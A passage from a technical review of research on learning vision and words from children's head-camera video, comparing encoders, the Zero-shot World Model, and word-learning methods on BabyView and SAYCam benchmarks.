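Encoders trained on head-camera video seem able to tell the test objects apart. Frank and colleagues averaged each encoder's embeddings of all the photographs in a category, then checked whether a given photograph lay closer to its own category's average than to the averages of three others. All six encoders were nearly perfect on the Konkle objects. The check is lenient because each photograph contributes to its own category's average, but the result agrees with the linear probe's high score on the same kind of photographs with Sam's encoder.

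The model has trouble when it must learn a word from speech in a cluttered room. One explanation is that the recordings differ from the test, which uses product-style photographs and so favors encoders trained on web images. To remove that advantage, Frank and colleagues built a second four-choice test from BabyView, with 603 frames in 82 categories, all from non-English videos that no model had used for learning words. The off-the-shelf encoders still scored clearly higher, even though the child-view encoders had trained on those same videos, since their visual training included every recording regardless of language.

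On these frames, too, the child-view encoders were only modestly worse at sorting objects by category average. The difference may lie in how tightly each encoder groups its examples. If an encoder places all cups close together, a few well-matched utterances are enough to show which region "cup" belongs to. When cups are scattered according to lighting, angle and what else is on the table, their average may still be distinctive, but a learner that gets one good example among nine bad ones will have trouble finding it. Frank and colleagues connect their result to a related, older argument in psychology that children learn words more easily if they already expect a word to name a whole object and members of a category to share a shape.

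Both types of encoder use the DINOv3 objective and come in the same three sizes, so they differ mostly in their data and somewhat in computing power. The off-the-shelf encoders had about 170 times as many images, and those images were curated photographs instead of consecutive frames from a helmet camera. We can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed. The earlier result with ImageNet, where 1.4 million photographs produced a better encoder than 16 million frames, suggests that the kind of image accounts for a large part of the effect.

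A direct test would be to train DINOv3 on 9.7 million images from the curated collection, the same number as in BabyView. If that encoder supported word learning nearly as well as the off-the-shelf ones, the result would point to the kind of image as the reason child-view encoders do worse. If it did no better than a child-view encoder, the result would point to the number of images. Training more encoders on a tenth and a third of the BabyView frames would show whether more video makes a child-view encoder better for word learning. The existing curves can't show this because every child-view encoder was trained on all the available video.

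The contrast shows that DINOv3, a method developed on curated web images, learns much less from head-camera frames than from those images. It doesn't show that the frames contain too little to learn from. A model trained with another objective might learn more from the same 9.7 million frames, for example by using their order, which DINOv3 ignores because it treats each frame as a separate picture. Aw and colleagues' model, which learned from BabyView as video, takes this approach.

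## A different way of learning to see from the same footage

The Zero-shot World Model (ZWM), which Aw and colleagues trained on the 868-hour BabyView release, learns almost entirely from small changes in video, such as a mug's slight shift in the frame over a third of a second. It is the strongest evidence so far that a different algorithm can get much more out of child-view video. "Zero-shot" means that the model performs a task without training on it or using labelled examples. "World model" means that one can use it to forecast what would happen in a scene if something in it changed.

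### Predicting a frame from a tenth of its patches

Each training example is a pair of frames 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. A frame measures 256 × 256 pixels and divides into 1,024 patches of 8 × 8 pixels. The network receives the whole first frame and about 102 randomly chosen patches of the second, and has to fill in the rest:

$$\hat f_2 = \Psi(f_1,\ 10\%\ \text{of}\ f_2)$$

Here Ψ is the network, and training reduces the squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one. The process uses no labels or words. Like Orhan's encoders, ZWM is a masked autoencoder, but all the missing patches are in the second frame.

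Suppose a toddler is looking at a red mug and turns her head. A hundred scattered patches of the second frame are too few to show what the mug looks like, but the first frame shows that in full. The first frame can't show how things are about to move, but the revealed patches can. If one of them contains a piece of red rim 20 pixels to the left of where the rim was, the whole mug has probably moved 20 pixels to the left. The network therefore does best by taking appearance from the first frame and motion from the revealed patches.

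Aw and colleagues checked this on 100 internet video clips. They kept a fifth of the second frame's patches hidden and measured the error only on those. Revealing 10 of the 1,024 patches cut the error by 65%, and revealing a tenth of the patches cut it by 90%. So a few patches contain most of the information about motion. Moving one of them can change the motion that the network predicts without changing how anything looks.

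### Reading out motion, depth and outlines

ZWM outputs only a predicted picture. To get anything else from it, Aw and colleagues run the network with and without a small change to the input and compare the predictions.

The simplest case is optical flow, which records where each point in one frame has moved to in another. To follow a point on the mug, they paint a small white dot on it in the first frame and run the network twice, once with the dot and once without, revealing the same patches of the second frame both times. The two predictions differ most where the network has moved the dot, and so where the point has moved.

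Depth uses the same dot on two pictures taken at the same moment by side-by-side cameras, which stand in for two eyes. A point at distance *Z* shifts between the pictures by

$$d = \frac{fB}{Z}$$

where *f* is the focal length and *B* the distance between the cameras. A mug one metre away shifts four times as far as a wall four metres away, so the point that shifts less is the farther one. ZWM never trained on such pairs. It supplies the matching of points, and the readout supplies the geometry.

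Finding an object's outline takes more steps. Suppose a photograph shows a mug next to a book, and we want the outline of the mug. The photograph serves as the first frame. In the second frame we place only one patch of the mug, moved 30 pixels to the right, and the corners of the photograph, left where they were. The network fills in the rest. In the training videos, when part of a mug moved, the rest of it moved too, so the network draws the whole mug 30 pixels to the right and leaves the book and the table in place. Optical flow between the photograph and the generated frame is about 30 pixels on the mug and close to zero everywhere else. Keeping only the pixels with a large flow gives the outline.

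Fixing the corners indicates to the network that the camera is still. Otherwise, a displaced patch could mean that the camera had turned, which would shift the whole scene. Aw and colleagues repeat the procedure in eight directions, with shifts of 25 to 35 pixels, and combine the results. This probably helps when objects touch, since a mug that moves right might push the book along, while one that moves left would not.

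They also built a small test of everyday physics from 100 pairs of photographs, in which a hand moves one or two objects on a table. The network receives the starting picture and the hand's new position and must predict what happens to the objects. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture.

### How far 868 hours goes

Aw and colleagues trained the same network on three video collections to find out how much the kind of video matters. The collections were BabyView, Kinetics-400, which has about 670 hours of varied YouTube clips, and a mixture of about 7,000 hours of internet video and research datasets. They report that the version trained on BabyView kept most of the performance of the other two.

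The table compares BabyView with the largest collection, for networks of 170 million and one billion weights. The flow score is the share of points the model places correctly, averaged over five tolerances from 1 to 16 pixels. In the depth test, the model picks the farther of two points, and random guessing would score 50%. The outline score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area the two cover together.

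| Model and training | Optical flow | Relative depth | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ZWM 170M, BabyView** | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.496 |
| **ZWM 1B, BabyView** | 65.0% | 89.3% | 0.500 |
| **ZWM 170M, 7,000 hours** | 71.3% | 98.1% | 0.522 |
| **ZWM 1B, 7,000 hours** | 74.0% | 96.1% | 0.610 |
| **Best supervised system** | 62.5% | 100.0% | 0.622 |

The supervised systems learned from correct answers for the task being tested, so it is impressive that a model trained on helmet-camera footage comes close to them. But some of the comparisons favor ZWM more than they appear to. Every system in the flow test received only two frames, while CoTracker3 normally follows points through a whole video. It scores 58.0% with two frames and 74.5% with the full clip. On synthetic videos, the BabyView model was slightly behind the supervised systems.

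Aw and colleagues say that their BabyView model exceeds 90% on depth, but only the smaller network does, scoring 94.2% against the larger one's 89.3%. The difference matters less than it sounds because the standard test has just 103 examples, of which the networks got 97 and 92 right. Most of the other depth systems they tested also worked from a single picture. FoundationStereo, the supervised system that received both pictures, made no mistakes.

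The data still matter, even with this algorithm. Making the network six times larger raised the outline score by 0.004 with BabyView and by 0.088 with the 7,000-hour collection. A larger network could evidently learn a good deal more about objects, but not from BabyView. The bigger collection is also more varied, so we can't tell whether the larger network gained so little from BabyView because of the amount of video or the kind.

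Aw and colleagues trained another version on only 132 hours of BabyView footage, about 12 days of waking life, recorded by one child between the ages of 9 and 30 months. Yet on most tasks it performed similarly to the version trained on all of BabyView.

They then trained the network on a single pass through the same child's video in order of age, shuffling the clips only within windows of five minutes, 30 minutes or a day. Networks often lose what they learned early when the material arrives in order, which is how children experience it. The scores were again similar on every task. For these abilities at least, a model doesn't need hundreds of passes over the same recordings, which the word learner trained on Sam's video could make.

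### DINOv3 and V-JEPA2 on the same video

We would learn little about ZWM's algorithm from a high score if any modern method could do as well on BabyView. Aw and colleagues therefore trained two others, DINOv3 and V-JEPA2, on the same 868 hours. V-JEPA2 is a video model that predicts the missing parts of a clip as embeddings instead of pixels.

Neither model outputs flow, depth or outlines directly, so the researchers added a simple readout to each, based on matching patches. For flow, the readout takes the embedding of a patch in the first frame and finds the most similar patch in the second. For depth, it does the same between the left and right pictures. For outlines, it collects the patches that resemble a chosen one. The table gives the scores with this readout, including ZWM's.

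| Model | Trained on | Optical flow | Relative depth | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ZWM 170M** | BabyView | 52.6% | 87.2% | 0.417 |
| **ZWM 170M** | 7,000 hours | 45.5% | 74.4% | 0.383 |
| **DINOv3** | BabyView | 34.9% | 72.8% | 0.484 |
| **DINOv3** | Web images | 37.5% | 63.1% | 0.484 |
| **V-JEPA2** | BabyView | 21.5% | 68.0% | 0.373 |
| **V-JEPA2** | Internet video | 29.3% | 46.6% | 0.252 |

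With the same readout and the same footage, ZWM does much better than DINOv3 on flow and depth. Both tasks depend on matching points between two pictures, which ZWM's training rewards directly. DINOv3 does better on outlines, which have more to do with recognising things. Given pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, it scores 0.519 on outlines, higher than ZWM does even with its own, better readout (0.496 and 0.500). Aw and colleagues regard 256 × 256 as the fair comparison because ZWM receives pictures of that size. But DINOv3's patches are twice as wide, so it needs the larger pictures to have as many patches as ZWM.

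ZWM's lead on flow and depth can be measured in hours of footage. On any task where ZWM trained on one child's 132 hours beats DINOv3 trained on all 868 hours, ZWM's effective data multiplier over DINOv3 is at least 6.6, if the readout counts as part of the method.

However, the matching readout is probably an unreliable measure of what a network has learned. In the table, V-JEPA2 does worse than chance at depth when trained on a vast collection of internet video, but scores more than 20 points higher when trained on BabyView alone. Under matching, ZWM also scores higher on all three tasks after training on BabyView than after training on 7,000 hours of varied video, but its own readout reverses the order on each task. Neither network is likely to have learned less from the larger collection. The information is probably there in a form that simple matching doesn't reach.

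Coarse patches add to the problem. In the flow test, DINOv3 divided each picture into a 14 × 14 grid, compared with 32 × 32 for ZWM, although the score rewards placing a point to within a pixel. Aw and colleagues zoomed in repeatedly to compensate. They also say that poor scores don't show that these models lack useful representations, only that the representations can't be reached without further training. Training the same kind of small readout on every network would be a better test of what each one had learned, though the test would no longer be zero-shot.

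The physics test avoids some of these difficulties because V-JEPA2 makes predictions, which Aw and colleagues scored directly. Standard V-JEPA2 was right on 96% of trials. When trained on BabyView, it was right on only 37%, so its predictions were usually closer to the starting picture than to the outcome. The smaller ZWM, when compared using pixels, was right on 98% of trials after training on the 7,000-hour collection and 94% after training on BabyView. This is the clearest sign that ZWM learns better from a child's footage. However, V-JEPA2 was trained with its default settings, which its designers chose for a much larger dataset, and it might have done better with tuning.

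### Training objective or readout

ZWM's lead could come from what the network learned or from how it was read out. To separate the two, Aw and colleagues trained versions of the 170-million-weight network with patches hidden equally in both frames, then tested every version with both readouts. All the versions were trained on BabyView.

| Patches hidden in training | Readout | Optical flow | Relative depth | Outlines |
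|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90% of second frame** | Perturb and compare | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.496 |
| **90% of second frame** | Matching | 52.6% | 87.2% | 0.417 |
| **90% of both frames** | Perturb and compare | 54.2% | 71.8% | 0.479 |
| **90% of both frames** | Matching | 34.4% | 69.5% | 0.379 |
| **45% of both frames** | Perturb and compare | 48.2% | 73.8% | 0.213 |
| **45% of both frames** | Matching | 12.7% | 54.3% | 0.163 |

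The standard combination is the best on every task, but the reason differs from task to task. For depth, the objective matters most. Hiding 90% of both frames lowers the score by 22 points with ZWM's own readout, while switching the readout to matching lowers it by only seven. The seven-point figure is approximate because the matching score comes from 164 examples, some of them flipped pictures, while the other score apparently comes from the 103 upright ones. For outlines, the readout matters more. The same change of objective lowers the score by 0.017, while the change of readout lowers it by 0.079.

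The version that hides 45% of each frame does much worse than the standard method, even though both leave the same total amount of picture visible. The standard method does better because it shows one complete frame and one nearly empty one. But part of the gap may arise because the perturb-and-compare readout supplies a complete first frame, which the other versions never received in training.

Aw and colleagues designed the readouts by hand, choosing the white dot, the fixed corners, the size of the shift and the rule that things which move together are one object. They argue that these are instructions rather than examples, and that any readout needs some, including the matching one. They also suggest that evolution could have built similar procedures into the brain, since the programs are short enough to fit in a genome. That is possible, but the experiments don't test it. Because the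 readouts were designed by hand, the "algorithm" in the dispute over data and algorithms includes a fair amount of human knowledge about vision, which an infant would have to inherit or learn.

The outline test also suits the readout, because the test defines objects as separate, bounded physical things and the readout outlines whatever moves together. The test comes from *SpelkeBench*, a set of 547 images that several of the same researchers helped to create. Mask2Former, one of the supervised systems, learned from people's labels for particular categories, and its versions score from 0.032 to 0.506 depending on the labels used.

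### Predicting brain responses

Aw and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't depend on the hand-designed readouts. They fitted a linear model that predicts brain activity from a network's internal activity in response to the same photograph, using brain scans of people and electrode recordings from macaques. A score of 1 means the prediction is as good as the noise in the recordings allows.

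Training V-JEPA2 on BabyView instead of its usual data lowered its score in the later visual areas by 10.4%. ZWM's score fell by 2.1% for the smaller network and 1.5% for the larger. In the human data, V-JEPA2's drop also grew steadily from the earliest visual area to the latest, while ZWM's stayed small throughout.

These percentages exaggerate the difference between the resulting models. When trained on BabyView, the two sizes of ZWM average 0.97 and 1.01 in the later areas, and V-JEPA2 averages 0.96. V-JEPA2 lost more mainly because it started higher, at 1.07, compared with 0.99 and 1.03 for ZWM. Its training data also shrank far more, since its usual training set is much larger than ZWM's 7,000 hours. The comparison supports the claim that ZWM's objective is less sensitive to the change of video, but it gives little reason to think that ZWM learns a much better representation of what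 things are.

### What would have to carry over to words

ZWM learns no names or categories, as Aw and colleagues acknowledge. To predict the next third of a second of video, a network has to encode that the mug in view will keep looking much the same. It doesn't have to group that mug with the blue one in the cupboard, as a learner must in order to use the word "mug". So the network could be excellent at following objects and still support word learning no better than a child-view DINOv3.

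Measuring how well ZWM recognises ImageNet photographs would help to settle this. After training V-JEPA2 on BabyView, Aw and colleagues checked that the training had worked by fitting a classifier to the model's output. The classifier labelled ImageNet photographs with 53% accuracy. They don't report this score for ZWM. If ZWM scored much higher, its objective would have improved recognition as well as the perception of motion.

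The more direct experiment would replace DINOv3 with ZWM's frozen encoder in the word-learning model of Frank and colleagues, keeping the same utterances and four-choice test. The DINOv3 encoder that Aw and colleagues trained on the same 868 hours would be the natural control, because only the visual algorithm would differ. A large gain would show that the poor results of child-view encoders in word learning were partly due to the visual algorithm. If there were no gain, ZWM's success would matter little for word learning.

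No published work seems to have joined ZWM to words yet. Frank and colleagues come closest, since three of them also worked on ZWM, but they used DINOv3 encoders throughout. They list better models of visual learning from children's experience among the critical next steps. *Objects Before Words* describes BabyMind, a system that keeps the contrastive training used on Sam's recordings and adds outlines of the objects in nearby frames. An automatic mask generator supplies these outlines, but ZWM could supply such outlines after learning from child-view video alone.

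Outlines of this kind would suit some words better than others. A mug moves as one piece, so its outline would separate it from the table and the book. But a child's hand and the mug it is holding move together, so the readout might treat them as one object just when a parent is naming the mug. Sam's test also included "floor," "sand" and "kitchen," but the floor hardly ever moves, sand doesn't hold together, and a kitchen is not an object.

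It might also be a mistake to finish learning to see before starting on words. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) trains a model from scratch to see and to link words with images at the same time, in one pass through a child's recordings in chronological order. This is close to the age-ordered test of ZWM with speech added, except that the visual part learns by contrasting images instead of predicting the next frame. Aw and colleagues hope future work will combine their own model with the language children hear.

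The contest Lin and colleagues set up would be a convenient test for a word learner built on ZWM. ZWM learned from the same BabyView release, so the word learner could enter without any other video, and its score could be compared directly with the baselines'.

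## Changes to the word-learning algorithm on the same footage

A learner could also learn more from a child's recordings by better identifying what each utterance refers to. CVCL, the contrastive model trained on Sam's recordings, matches each utterance to a whole frame, whether or not the frame shows what the speaker is talking about. Changing its language encoder made no consistent difference, so later attempts have mostly changed how the model links words to pictures or how it goes through the recordings.

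### Matching an utterance to objects

BabyMind, the system from *Objects Before Words*, adds a second way of learning to CVCL. Suppose a parent says "here's your cup" two seconds before the cup comes into view. CVCL draws one frame at random from the few seconds before the next utterance, and that frame may not contain a cup. BabyMind trains on that frame as CVCL does, but it also draws several more frames from those seconds and collects the objects in all of them.

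A mask generator outlines up to 24 regions in each frame. BabyMind averages the vision encoder's output inside each outline, giving each region, such as a cup or a table, its own embedding. It then goes through the frames in order. If a region is similar enough to one from an earlier frame, it joins that region's track. Otherwise, it starts a new one. A cup that appears in four frames therefore counts as one candidate object.

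The model describes each track, and the utterance, by its resemblance to 64 prototypes, which are recurring patterns that it learns during training. The overlap between the two descriptions gives a similarity *a<sub>r</sub>* between the utterance and track *r*. Nobody has labelled which track the utterance is about, so BabyMind uses multiple-instance learning, a way of training on a set of candidates when at most a few of them are right. The score for the whole set is

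$$S = \tau \log \sum_{r} \exp(a_r/\tau)$$

With τ = 0.05, *S* is close to the similarity of the best track. Training raises *S* for true pairings and lowers it for mismatched ones. Each track's share of the update is proportional to exp(*a<sub>r</sub>*/τ), so if the cup's similarity is 0.6, the table's 0.3 and a bib's 0.2, the cup gets more than 99% of the update.

Every set also includes a "null track", an adjustable embedding that stands for "no referent". For "grandma's coming tomorrow", the null track might have a similarity of 0.4 and three visible objects 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The null track would then receive 97% of the update, so the utterance would hardly affect what the model learns about the objects.

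This protection is only partial, because CVCL's original loss still matches every utterance to a whole frame and has ten times the weight of the object-matching loss. Another term moves the frame's embedding towards the best-matching real object, even if the null track matched better. The paper doesn't test BabyMind without the null track, so we can't tell how much that track helps.

BabyMind scored 72.8% on the version of Sam's test with 15 mutually exclusive categories, compared with 70.2% for CVCL retrained in the same software. The researchers also tested BabyMind with one part of the method removed at a time.

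| Version | Accuracy, 15 categories |
|---|---|
| **CVCL, retrained** | 70.2% |
| **BabyMind** | 72.8% |
| **Without object matching** | 70.3% |
| **Without moving the frame's embedding towards the chosen object** | 71.2% |
| **Without tracking** | 72.1% |
| **Without the term that keeps a track consistent across frames** | 72.5% |

The gain of 2.6 points is 39 more correct answers in 1,500 trials. A model that knows some words and guesses the rest would gain that much by learning about half a word more. All the scores come from a single random seed, so luck could account for some of the difference, and the 0.3 points for consistent tracks mean very little. When the researchers removed object matching, the score returned almost exactly to CVCL's, which is somewhat reassuring.

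The largest gains were for things that are often small or partly hidden. "Basket" rose from 29% to 42%, "foot" from 26% to 39% and "hand" from 23% to 31%, which is still not far above guessing. But "ball" fell from 86% to 75%. The paper suggests that imperfect masks and tracks can interfere when the whole frame already gives the model enough information.

BabyMind also breaks the fixed-data condition, because its masks come from a generator in the style of Segment Anything, a model that Meta trained on millions of outside photographs. The word learner never sees those photographs, but it benefits from what the generator learned about where objects begin and end. The 2.6-point gain therefore comes from both a better algorithm and some outside visual knowledge. Using outlines from ZWM instead would allow a cleaner test of the algorithm.

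### Letting words match nothing

Pal, Banerjee and Pani (2026), in *GAVAGAI*, give the "no referent" option a larger role. They start from a captioning model, which learns to produce an utterance word by word from its frame, and add a loss that links individual words to parts of the picture. The method keeps only content words, such as "ball" and "hungry", and divides the frame into 12 regions. Let *P<sub>ij</sub>* be the share of word *i* that goes to region *j*, with *j* = 0 standing for NOTHING. The shares must satisfy

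$$\sum_{j=0}^{12} P_{ij} = 1, \qquad \sum_i P_{ij} \le b_j \quad \text{for } j \ge 1$$

The method must assign each word to a region or to NOTHING. Each region can take at most *b<sub>j</sub>* words, but NOTHING can take any number. Within these limits, the method favours the regions whose embeddings best match the word. It also keeps a running record of which words and regions go together more often than chance would predict, and uses it when assigning words in later scenes.

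On a four-choice test with frames from Sam's recordings, the captioning model alone scored 32.4%. When every word had to match some region, the score fell to 28.1%. Adding the NOTHING option raised it to 41.5%, and adding the limits raised it to 48.7%. Pal and colleagues estimate that 74% of the content words in the recordings named nothing in view. Without the NOTHING option, the model attaches these words to things that are nearly always visible, such as hands and floors.

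They describe the limits as a form of mutual exclusivity, a child's tendency to assume that a new word names something that doesn't already have a name. But an average region's limit is 1.2 times the number of content words in an average utterance, so it could absorb the whole utterance. In practice, the limits seem mainly to restrict regions that appear unusually often, because the method lowers *b<sub>j</sub>* for those. With equal limits for all regions, the model scored only 43.1%, so most of the benefit probably comes from discounting the background.

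The gain of 16 points is much larger than BabyMind's, but the original model was very weak. Even the improved version scored below CVCL's 61.6%, although the two were tested on different frames. Its vision encoder also started from DINOv2, which was trained on internet images. The method therefore fixes much of what makes captioning unsuitable for this kind of speech, but it doesn't show that a model can learn more from Sam's footage than CVCL did.

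Their simulations also suggest that a learner can recover only a limited amount when most words have no referent. With 60 possible objects, the full method raised accuracy from 39.2% to 70.0% when a fifth of the content words had no referent, but only from 5.8% to 7.5% when four fifths had none.

### Going through the recordings once, in order

CVCL could go through its training pairs up to 400 times in shuffled order, while Sam lived through the recorded months only once. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has argued that this difference undermines any conclusion about children. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* responds with BabyCL, which trains on Sam's 221 hours of video in chronological order and relies on stored memories instead of repeated passes.

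BabyCL has one memory for stretches of video and another for frame-utterance pairs. Each has a short-term part that holds the latest material (up to 10% of the whole stream) and a long-term part that holds a random sample of earlier material (up to 50%). New material arrives once every eight training steps, and the steps in between reuse what is in memory. Three quarters of each batch trains vision alone, teaching the model to recognise two altered copies of a frame as the same frame and to tell which stretch of about three minutes a frame came from. The remaining quarter trains the link between words and images with CVCL's loss.

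| Training on Sam's recordings | Accuracy on frames from Sam's footage |
|---|---|
| **CVCL, 400 shuffled passes** | 57.3% ± 1.1 |
| **CVCL, one pass** | 27.5% ± 3.1 |
| **CVCL, one pass with as much training as BabyCL** | 36.4% ± 2.3 |
| **BabyCL** | 43.4% ± 1.5 |

BabyCL recovers about half of what CVCL loses when limited to one pass, but remains 14 points behind the version of CVCL trained with shuffled passes. Its seven-point lead over CVCL with the same amount of training may not come entirely from better use of memory, because BabyCL also learned from video without speech, while the one-pass versions of CVCL trained only on frame-utterance pairs.

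"One pass" is also a generous description, because BabyCL can store more than half of the video. When the researchers cut the visual memory to a fifth of its normal size, BabyCL's best score fell from 45.0% to 38.5%, only a point above the best score for CVCL with replay.

BabyCL therefore doesn't show that the footage contains more than CVCL extracts. It shows how much CVCL depends on rehearsal.

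### Blind spots, gaze and pointing

In *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025) changed how the vision encoder learns. They trained masked autoencoders on 194 hours of Sam's video. Instead of hiding a random 90% of each clip, as is usual, they hid the parts of a scene that the eyes see poorly or not at all, which they define as the blind spots and everything outside the central 60 degrees of vision. They then froze the encoders and trained CVCL's word learner on top of them.

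On Sam's four-choice test, the encoder with random masking scored 0.73 points higher, so the more natural method made little difference. The blind spots contributed little. They cover about 6% of the picture, and an encoder trained with only the blind spots hidden was much worse at classifying Sam's frames (45.4%, against 57.3% when the edges of the picture were hidden too).

Shi and colleagues also compared the video encoders with DINO, an encoder trained on still images from Sam's video. DINO classified Sam's frames about 15 points more accurately, but the word learner scored only about 3.6 points higher on the word test when it used DINO. They also trained the word learner on clips made of one still frame repeated 16 times, so it couldn't use any motion the video encoders had learned to represent.

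Gaze could help more, because it indicates which part of a cluttered frame the child is attending to. Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024), in *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, put eye trackers on toddlers playing with a partner and trained a model on the part of each frame around where the toddler was looking. This helped the model recognise an object from different angles. *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning* (2025) found that similar crops improved a model's object recognition and made it rely less on the background.

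Neither study taught a model any words, and SAYCam and BabyView don't record where the child is looking. A program could predict gaze from the video instead. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) does this for Ego4D, with a program trained on the part of Ego4D that has recorded gaze. But that footage comes from adults, who may look at different things than a toddler does, and using such a program in the EgoBabyVLM contest would bring in outside data.

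No published model seems to use a parent's gaze or pointing in SAYCam or BabyView to decide what a word refers to. Using more than one frame has helped only slightly so far. Tracking objects across nearby frames added 0.7 points to BabyMind's score, and Frank and colleagues gained only a little from searching nearby frames and regions.

### Entries to the EgoBabyVLM contest

No published paper seems to report a model trained only on BabyView that beats the contest's baselines, the best of which scores 53.6%. No new algorithm has therefore been shown to close any of the gap to web-trained models. The leaderboard could include results that nobody has written up, since an entry needs only a file of scores. Meta's *What a submission is* asks for at least three training runs and says that entries get a "verified" mark if the organisers can reproduce their scores from the code.

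Retraining BabyMind and GAVAGAI on BabyView would not be enough to qualify them for the contest, because the rules forbid outside data at every stage, including encoder training. Both would also need a new source of regions, and GAVAGAI would need a new vision encoder. BabyCL and the masking method would be easier to adapt. The contest is only months old, and training a whole system on 863 hours of video takes time, so the lack of a successful entry is weak evidence that the problem can't be solved.

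### Why the gains have been small

Part of the reason could be that CVCL already scores too close to the maximum on Sam's test for an improvement to show. It scores between 86% and 94% on "ball", "car", "computer", "crib", "puzzle" and "stairs". But there is plenty of room to improve on "hand", "foot" and "basket", and even more on the Konkle photographs. BabyMind raised the score on 65 of the Konkle categories only from 34.3% to 35.4%, about one more word, and the score on cropped objects from COCO from 32.8% to 33.1%. A large improvement that couldn't show on Sam's test should have appeared on these pictures.

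The changes to the algorithm have also been fairly modest. BabyMind keeps CVCL's loss as its main objective, and blind-spot masking changes which patches are missing but not the task. Researchers have mostly tried these ideas one at a time on one child's recordings. Many methods remain untested, including models that use social cues. Frank and colleagues also suggest models that learn "on the fly" which utterances are informative. Their results give some idea of how much this might help, since their best model improved by about seven points when Gemini selected the aligned pairs.

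Poor visual features are probably the bigger obstacle. In the same study, replacing a child-view encoder with an off-the-shelf one made far more difference than filtering. Searching nearby frames helped mainly when the encoder was already good. This makes sense because an algorithm can pick the right object out of ten candidates only if it can roughly tell which past objects each one resembles.

Shi and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict this. A much better encoder barely improved word learning in their tests, but they used Sam's footage, where familiar rooms and favourite toys may let a weak encoder do well. With only about 37,500 utterances, many words may also have had too few good examples for a better encoder to make much difference.

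### How large a gain would count

A gain of two or three points doesn't support the view that the algorithm is the main bottleneck, even if it holds up in repeated runs. When Vong and Lake roughly tripled the automatically transcribed speech from Sam's recordings, their score rose by 6.3 points. At that rate, BabyMind's 2.6-point gain is about what 1.6 times as much speech would produce. This conversion is rough because the two tests used different categories and familiar rooms may have contributed to the 6.3 points. But a 1.6-fold increase is very small compared with the difference between Sam's 61 hours and the thousands of hours a toddler has had.

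In the contest, the same 2.6 points would close about a tenth of the gap between the best baseline and the large version of CLIP. The baseline's score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across three runs, so a gain that small would be hard to tell from chance.

A more demanding standard is the 66.5% that Lin and colleagues reached by replacing BabyView with captioned photographs and keeping the training method the same. If a model trained only on BabyView reached 66.5%, that would be strong evidence for the algorithmic view, because it would show that a better algorithm can raise the score as much as that change of data did, about 13 points. A score of 60% would still be a substantial advance, closing a quarter of the gap to CLIP, but it would leave more of the gap to explain.

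Researchers could also test which part of a successful system was responsible for its success by training all four combinations of the old and new vision encoders with the old and new word learners. If poor vision has kept the gains from better word learning small, the new word learner should help much more with the new encoder than with the old one.

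## Why different tests give different verdicts

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about what a model can learn from BabyView. Lin and colleagues conclude that their models perform "near chance", and the best scored 53.4% on the word tasks of Machine-DevBench. Frank and colleagues report 81.6% on their test of 60 objects. Most of the disagreement comes from the vision encoder, and much of the rest comes from the tests.

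### Correcting for guessing

Guessing earns more on a two-choice test than on a four-choice one, so the raw percentages aren't comparable. The usual correction is

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{100 - \text{chance}}$$

It gives 0% for pure guessing and 100% for a perfect score. If a model either knows a word or picks at random, the corrected score is the share of the tested words that it knows. For CVCL's 61.6% on Sam's own footage, Frank and colleagues' 81.6% and Lin and colleagues' 53.4%, it gives

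$$\frac{61.6-25}{75}=48.8\%,\qquad \frac{81.6-25}{75}=75.5\%,\qquad \frac{53.4-50}{50}=6.8\%$$

The correction widens the gap between the two BabyView scores from 28 points to 69. Lin and colleagues correct some of their vision scores this way, but not their word and sentence scores.

The correction for guessing handles partial knowledge badly. Suppose a model can always narrow four pictures down to a cat and a dog but can't tell which is which. It scores 50% on the four-choice test, or 33% after correction. On a two-choice test of cat against dog, its corrected score is zero.

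A model's score can also be both "near chance" and "above chance", because the first describes the size of the score and the second describes how sure we are that it isn't luck. Frank and colleagues' test has 6,000 trials, so a score of 27% would be clearly above chance if the trials were independent. On the 1,792 noun trials of Machine-DevBench, a model that guessed would score between about 47.7% and 52.3% in 95% of runs. The BabyView model's 52.0% on nouns is inside that range.

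### Where the two studies differ

| | Lin and colleagues | Frank and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Vision encoder** | BabyView frames only | Internet images for the 81.6%; BabyView frames in other runs |
| **Training pairs** | 468,000, from 863 hours | Up to 1,686,105, from 2,441 hours |
| **Test words** | Nouns and adjectives, including some heard only once | 60 common objects |
| **Wrong pictures** | One, from the same category for nouns | Three, from other kinds of object |
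| **Style of picture** | Generated, realistic and cartoon | Photographs of single objects |
| **Version of the model tested** | Lowest loss on held-out pairs | Best score on 117 other kinds of object |

The encoder matters most. With child-view encoders, Frank and colleagues' models did about as badly as Vong and Lake's. The latter scored 28% to 37% on the same objects, or 4% to 16% after correction. Lin and colleagues' 6.8% falls within the corrected range, so the two studies roughly agree about models that have seen only a child's recordings.

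The amount of data probably explains some of the remaining difference. Frank and colleagues had 3.6 times as many pairs, and their child-view models scored clearly above chance only with the larger training sets.

Rare words lower a score in proportion to their number. If a third of the tested words are too rare to learn, a corrected score of 15% on the other words becomes 10% overall. But rare words can't fully explain Lin and colleagues' result. When they sorted nouns by how often each occurred in training, the models trained on better-matched datasets had their largest lead on the common nouns. The BabyView model therefore gained less from repetition than the others did.

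Because the distractors in Machine-DevBench are similar to the target, the test wouldn't detect broad knowledge, such as that "dog" refers to some kind of animal. Lin and colleagues' results on an older vocabulary test suggest that the BabyView model had little knowledge of this kind. That test shows the target alongside three other pictures, only one of which closely resembles it. A model that knew only broad categories should score about 45%, after allowing for the fifth of the words that never occur in BabyView. The BabyView model scored 30.0%, or 6.7% after correction for guessing, almost the same as on Machine-DevBench.

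The results may also have depended on how each team chose which version of its model to test. Frank and colleagues' method requires labelled pictures that resemble the test. Lin and colleagues chose the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, which requires no labelled pictures. But most of those pairs don't match, so that version may not have been the best at naming things. A few extra points would barely change a score of 81.6%, but could double a three-point margin over chance.

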